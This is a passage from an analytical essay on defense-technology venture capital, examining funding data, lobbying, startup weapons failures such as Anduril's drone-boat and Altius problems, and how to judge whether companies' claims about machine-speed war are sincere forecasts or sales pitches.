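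Panter suspects that the companies' real business is software. A drone swarm needs a program to coordinate it, such as Anduril's Lattice or Shield AI's Hivemind, and a company could sell the drones at little or no profit and then charge for licenses and updates for decades. Schwarz thinks a plausible threat of war is enough to make investors rich, and that an actual war would be the best way to make the industry grow fast. But Panter thinks betting a company on a world war would be foolish, and that the safer plan is to make its software indispensable in peacetime. His account also gives companies a motive to exaggerate the speed of war, because a program that coordinates weapons is worth more if people can't keep up without it.

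Other critics have repeated the charge, but not always with new evidence. *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation*, from the Canadian arms-control group Project Ploughshares, cites Schwarz for the warning about "hyperbolic" claims. Its most useful suggestion is that defense ministries need better ways to check what companies tell them.

### The money and the lobbyists

Venture capitalists put a record $37.9 billion into defense technology across 269 deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*. The figure comes from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, which reported the same total for all of 2024.

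Much of this money probably didn't go into weapons. PitchBook counts many technologies that armed forces might use, including computer chips, batteries and biotechnology. *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) breaks down the $54.8 billion that PitchBook counted in the year to June 2025.

| PitchBook category | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing and software | 16.5 | 30% |
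| Autonomous systems, including drones and defenses against them | 10.5 | 19% |
| Sensing, connectivity and security | 7.9 | 14% |
| Space technology | 7.8 | 14% |
| Renewable energy and storage | 4.6 | 8% |
| Biotechnology | 1.8 | 3% |
| "Defense-specific", including missiles, hypersonics and directed energy | 0.6 | 1% |
| Everything else | 5.2 | 9% |

If the record quarter had the same mix, about $7 billion went to autonomous systems and $0.4 billion to the "defense-specific" group. The real mix may have been quite different, but the definition was still broad in February 2026. *Defense Tech VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) counted Nvidia's roughly $20 billion deal with the AI chip designer Groq among the quarter's defense-technology exits. The Quincy Institute found press estimates ranging from $6 billion a year to $33 billion for 2022 alone.

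The Pentagon buys far less from startups than these investments might suggest. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that the 100 leading national security startups have raised over $118 billion in total and won $4.3 billion in awards in 2025. That is about 1 percent of the more than $450 billion the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. Government auditors reviewed 450 prototype awards the Defense Innovation Unit made between 2016 and 2023 and found that 14 percent had led to production. Among completed prototypes, the share was 51 percent. The higher figure is a fairer measure of whether the Pentagon buys what works, because many of the other projects were still under way.

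Investors themselves think the market is overheated. Early-stage defense startups have sold stakes at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue, and Trae Stephens of Anduril called the prices of mid-stage companies "completely disconnected from reality". Stephens has an interest here too, since those companies compete with Anduril for money and engineers. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, told Garfinkle that "tourist investors" may care more about who joined the last funding round than about what a company can do. This fits Schwarz's account of how hype raises valuations, though the hype may mislead other investors rather than generals.

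The pressure to show results has also grown. In January, Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* an analyst's view that startups would now have to prove they could turn funding into production at scale. A company can tell investors a good story for several years, but this gets harder once they judge it by how many drones it has built. When Tyler Sweatt of Second Front Systems gave his "existential" warning in November, Osmonbekov noted that investors want returns while the Pentagon has not sped up to match their spending. Both the threat and the pressure from investors may be real, and an audience can't tell from the word "existential" which one a speaker means.

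Investors spend some of their money on influence. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, according to Schwarz, though that covered all its interests, including cryptocurrency. Lockheed Martin, by comparison, spent more than $10 million. Companies also gain influence by hiring people officials already know. Schwarz cites a New York Times count of more than 50 former Pentagon officials working for venture firms. Mike Gallagher, who argued as a congressman for a rapid military buildup against China, resigned from the House in 2024 and joined Palantir.

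The Quincy Institute adds that retired officers who join venture firms don't count as lobbyists under current law, so they escape the limits on lobbying their former offices and don't have to report what they do. This is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't mean their advice is wrong. A retired officer may join a drone company because of the salary, because drones would have saved soldiers' lives, or both.

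Palantir told investors in a 2020 filing, which Schwarz quotes, that its court victory over the Army was a significant expansion of its "TAM", or total addressable market, meaning all the sales it could possibly make. The procurement rules Palantir relied on may still have been good for the Army. But when its executives ask Congress for a stronger preference for commercial software, they are also asking for a larger market.

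### Promises and performance

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of Anduril's failures. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped responding and sat motionless. Sailors warned that the failure could have led to deaths. That summer, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet in a ground test. In August, a test of its Anvil drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

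The newspaper also reported that Anduril's Altius attack drones had crashed or missed their targets in Ukraine, and that the Ukrainian security service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that such setbacks are typical of weapons development and don't point to fundamental flaws.

That is a good answer for the ground test, since engineers run tests to find faults before anyone depends on the product. It is a weaker one for the Altius, which failed when soldiers used it in war. Anduril's main promise is that it adapts quickly, so the important question is how long it took to send Ukraine a working version. By the time of the report, the security service still hadn't resumed using the drone. Schwarz also cites a 2024 complaint in The Economist that Anduril's software updates "are slow to arrive".

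Other American startups had similar trouble in Ukraine. The Quincy Institute cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that most small drones from US startups had performed badly there and were "expensive, glitchy and hard to repair". Ukrainian forces turned to Chinese drones instead. Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, admitted to the newspaper that American drones had a reputation for not working as well as others. Skydio then built a new model to cope better with jamming. Shield AI says its V-BAT kept flying through Russian jamming in 2024 and helped Ukrainian forces find air defense launchers to strike.

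In September 2025, a U.S. Army technology official wrote a memo about an early version of a battlefield network that Palantir and Anduril were building with others. The official called it "very high risk" because the Army couldn't control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform, Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and the Army said it had dealt with the problems within weeks.

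If so, the case supports Shyam Sankar's argument for putting software into use early and then fixing it. It also supports the security reviews that startups often describe as delay, because a review found the problem.

Rebellion Defense is the clearest example of a company that promised much more than it sold. It made AI software for military operations, had Eric Schmidt as a backer, and was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding. According to the Quincy Institute, it hired lobbyists and former Pentagon employees and made its future depend on winning a contract for a tool to detect battlefield threats. It never got the contract, and its chief executive resigned in 2023.

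The loss fell on Rebellion's investors. When an older contractor runs late under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers pay, so the startups' method has an advantage. But FitzGerald points out that private investors "don't advertise failures" and that Congress has little reason to investigate when little public money is at stake. The public therefore hears and learns much less about the startups that fail than about those that succeed.

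These cases show that startups have made promises they couldn't keep, but they don't establish a failure rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests Anduril ran in 2025, or how many went well. Older contractors have had expensive failures too, such as the Navy's Constellation frigate.

The Air Force's program for uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters allows a rare direct comparison between a startup and an established company. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, a drone maker that doesn't depend on venture capital, to build test aircraft. General Atomics first flew its jet in August 2025, and Anduril first flew its Fury at the end of October. Anduril explained that its jet had flown semi-autonomously from the first flight, which is harder. Both took about a year and a half, which is very fast for a military jet. Anduril kept its promise of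 speed, but an older company with a clear order and a simple enough aircraft was just as fast.

### False, untestable or self-interested

Critics who describe talk of speed as marketing may mean that the claims are false, that nobody can test them, or that the people who make them stand to gain. The evidence differs for each criticism.

Some of the claims are almost certainly false. Palmer Luckey has said that Anduril's AI weapons will give the United States "the ability to swiftly win any war we are forced to enter", but American forces had a large advantage in targeting speed over Iran and had still not won after nearly nine months. Other claims in the same sales pitch are true. A ship's crew has only seconds to stop a missile, and the Pentagon takes more than a decade to deliver a major weapon. Calling the whole argument false would mean ignoring what GAO, Congress's auditor, found about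 slow weapons procurement.

Schwarz mostly makes the more careful criticism that the claims are unverifiable. She says they aren't necessarily false or fraudulent, and that some may come true. Her criticism is fair for the forecast of machine-speed war, which usually comes without a date. Paul Scharre thinks such a war could be several decades away, but a venture fund that closes in ten years will have paid out its profits before anyone knows whether he is right. The forecast can therefore raise a company's value for the fund's whole life without being tested.

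However, Schwarz applies the criticism too widely. Anyone will be able to check whether the X-BAT first flies when Shield AI forecast it would. Other claims can be tested only with access to secret information. For example, officials with security clearances can examine the assumptions behind the munitions war games, but voters and most journalists can't.

The critics also make claims that are hard to test. Schwarz warns that venture capital sows "latent possibilities for war", which is hard to check because possibilities that remain latent leave no evidence. *Beware the Hype* identifies her as vice-chair of a committee that works for arms control of military robots, and the Quincy Institute exists to argue for restraint. These are commitments rather than financial interests, but a reader who discounts Anduril's forecasts because of their source should examine the critics' forecasts with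 the same care.

Self-interest is the easiest part of the charge to prove and the hardest to use. The companies plainly gain if governments believe them, but that doesn't make them wrong, just as a roofer who says a roof is leaking may be right. What self-interest does is reduce how much anyone can learn from the statement. Probability theory expresses this with a simple rule:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

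Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a war will soon require faster weapons. Suppose also that a company selling such weapons would claim this 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the company's claim should raise the listener's estimate from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If the same claim came instead from an auditor who would make it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise from 50 percent to 80 percent.

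The numbers are invented, but the estimate never falls below 50 percent. A sales pitch is weak evidence for a claim, not evidence against it. Critics are therefore wrong to treat the profit motive as a refutation, and officials are wrong to treat a dozen executives saying the same thing as a dozen separate confirmations.

Evidence from people with nothing to sell should count for more. GAO is the best such source, but it confirms only that the Pentagon buys major weapons slowly. Scharre shares the forecast that machines may outpace people, though he draws a very different conclusion from it. He is also less disinterested than GAO, because his think tank accepts donations from defense companies. Schwarz herself grants that some defense processes might benefit from more agility, and that some autonomy could be an advantage in combat. These sources support several of the companies' premises,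 but give much less support to the conclusion that weapons should face fewer limits.

Established contractors can profit from slowness. Cost-plus contracts pay them more when work takes longer, and the Quincy Institute notes that they and their allies in Congress defend existing programs because of the revenue and jobs. An executive at one of these firms who recommends proven systems and careful review may be as self-interested as a founder who warns of machine-speed war. The two groups' interests also overlap, since Lockheed Martin and RTX run venture funds that let them profit from startups while they continue to build the weapons that startups want to replace.

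### How to tell a forecast from a sales pitch

A sincere forecaster should be willing to give a date and say what would prove the forecast wrong. Anduril has done something like this internally. Schwarz cites an Economist report that one of its teams used the slogan "China 27" and disregarded any weapon that wouldn't be ready for a conflict with China by 2027. That suggests real belief, because a company that only wanted to use fear to sell weapons could have kept working on profitable projects with later delivery dates. It doesn't show that the belief is correct. The deadline could have been sensible even if no war breaks out in 2027, but if the year passes without one and the slogan becomes "China 30", outsiders should trust the new date less.

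Published test results would help more than slogans. A useful report on an attack drone would state how many drones the company launched, how many reached the right target, how heavy the jamming was, and how long each fix took. It would include the failures, since ten filmed hits mean little if ninety misses went unfilmed.

Companies can reasonably object that an enemy would read the report and learn how to jam the drone. To prevent this, the Pentagon's testers could keep the details secret and publish only an overall success rate, or give the full data to GAO and the congressional committees. A company that resisted even this limited disclosure would appear to be protecting its sales. Testers could run an equivalent test of claims about decision speed by giving two headquarters staffs the same problem, only one of them with the software, and having officers judge the plans without knowing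 which staff had used it.

Recommendations that cost a company money are also good evidence of sincerity, but few of the industry's proposals do. Alexandr Wang's call for more AI testing would have brought Scale AI business, and Brandon Tseng's promise about full autonomy cost Shield AI little if, as he said, nobody wanted it. Brose's stricter standard for machines that hunt targets is a better example, because Anduril might sell more of them if the standard were looser. The strongest example comes from outside the defense industry. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon suggests that it was sincere about its limits on autonomous weapons, whether or not they were wise.

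Contract terms can show what a company believes. A seller confident that its drone can adapt to new jamming within two weeks could accept a contract that pays less for every week of delay. It could also let the customer move its data to a rival's software at any time, which would risk little if its product is as good as it claims. The startups' preference for fixed prices and self-funded development is already a signal of this kind, since they lose money if the product fails. But the signal is partial, because much of that money belongs to investors who expect most of their companies to fail.

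Lower barriers to entry helped Anduril when it was small, but as it grows, it has more to gain from keeping newcomers out. Panter expects the industry to end up with six or seven dominant contractors instead of five. If Anduril still campaigns for open competition once its own products are the established ones, its earlier arguments about speed will look more sincere.
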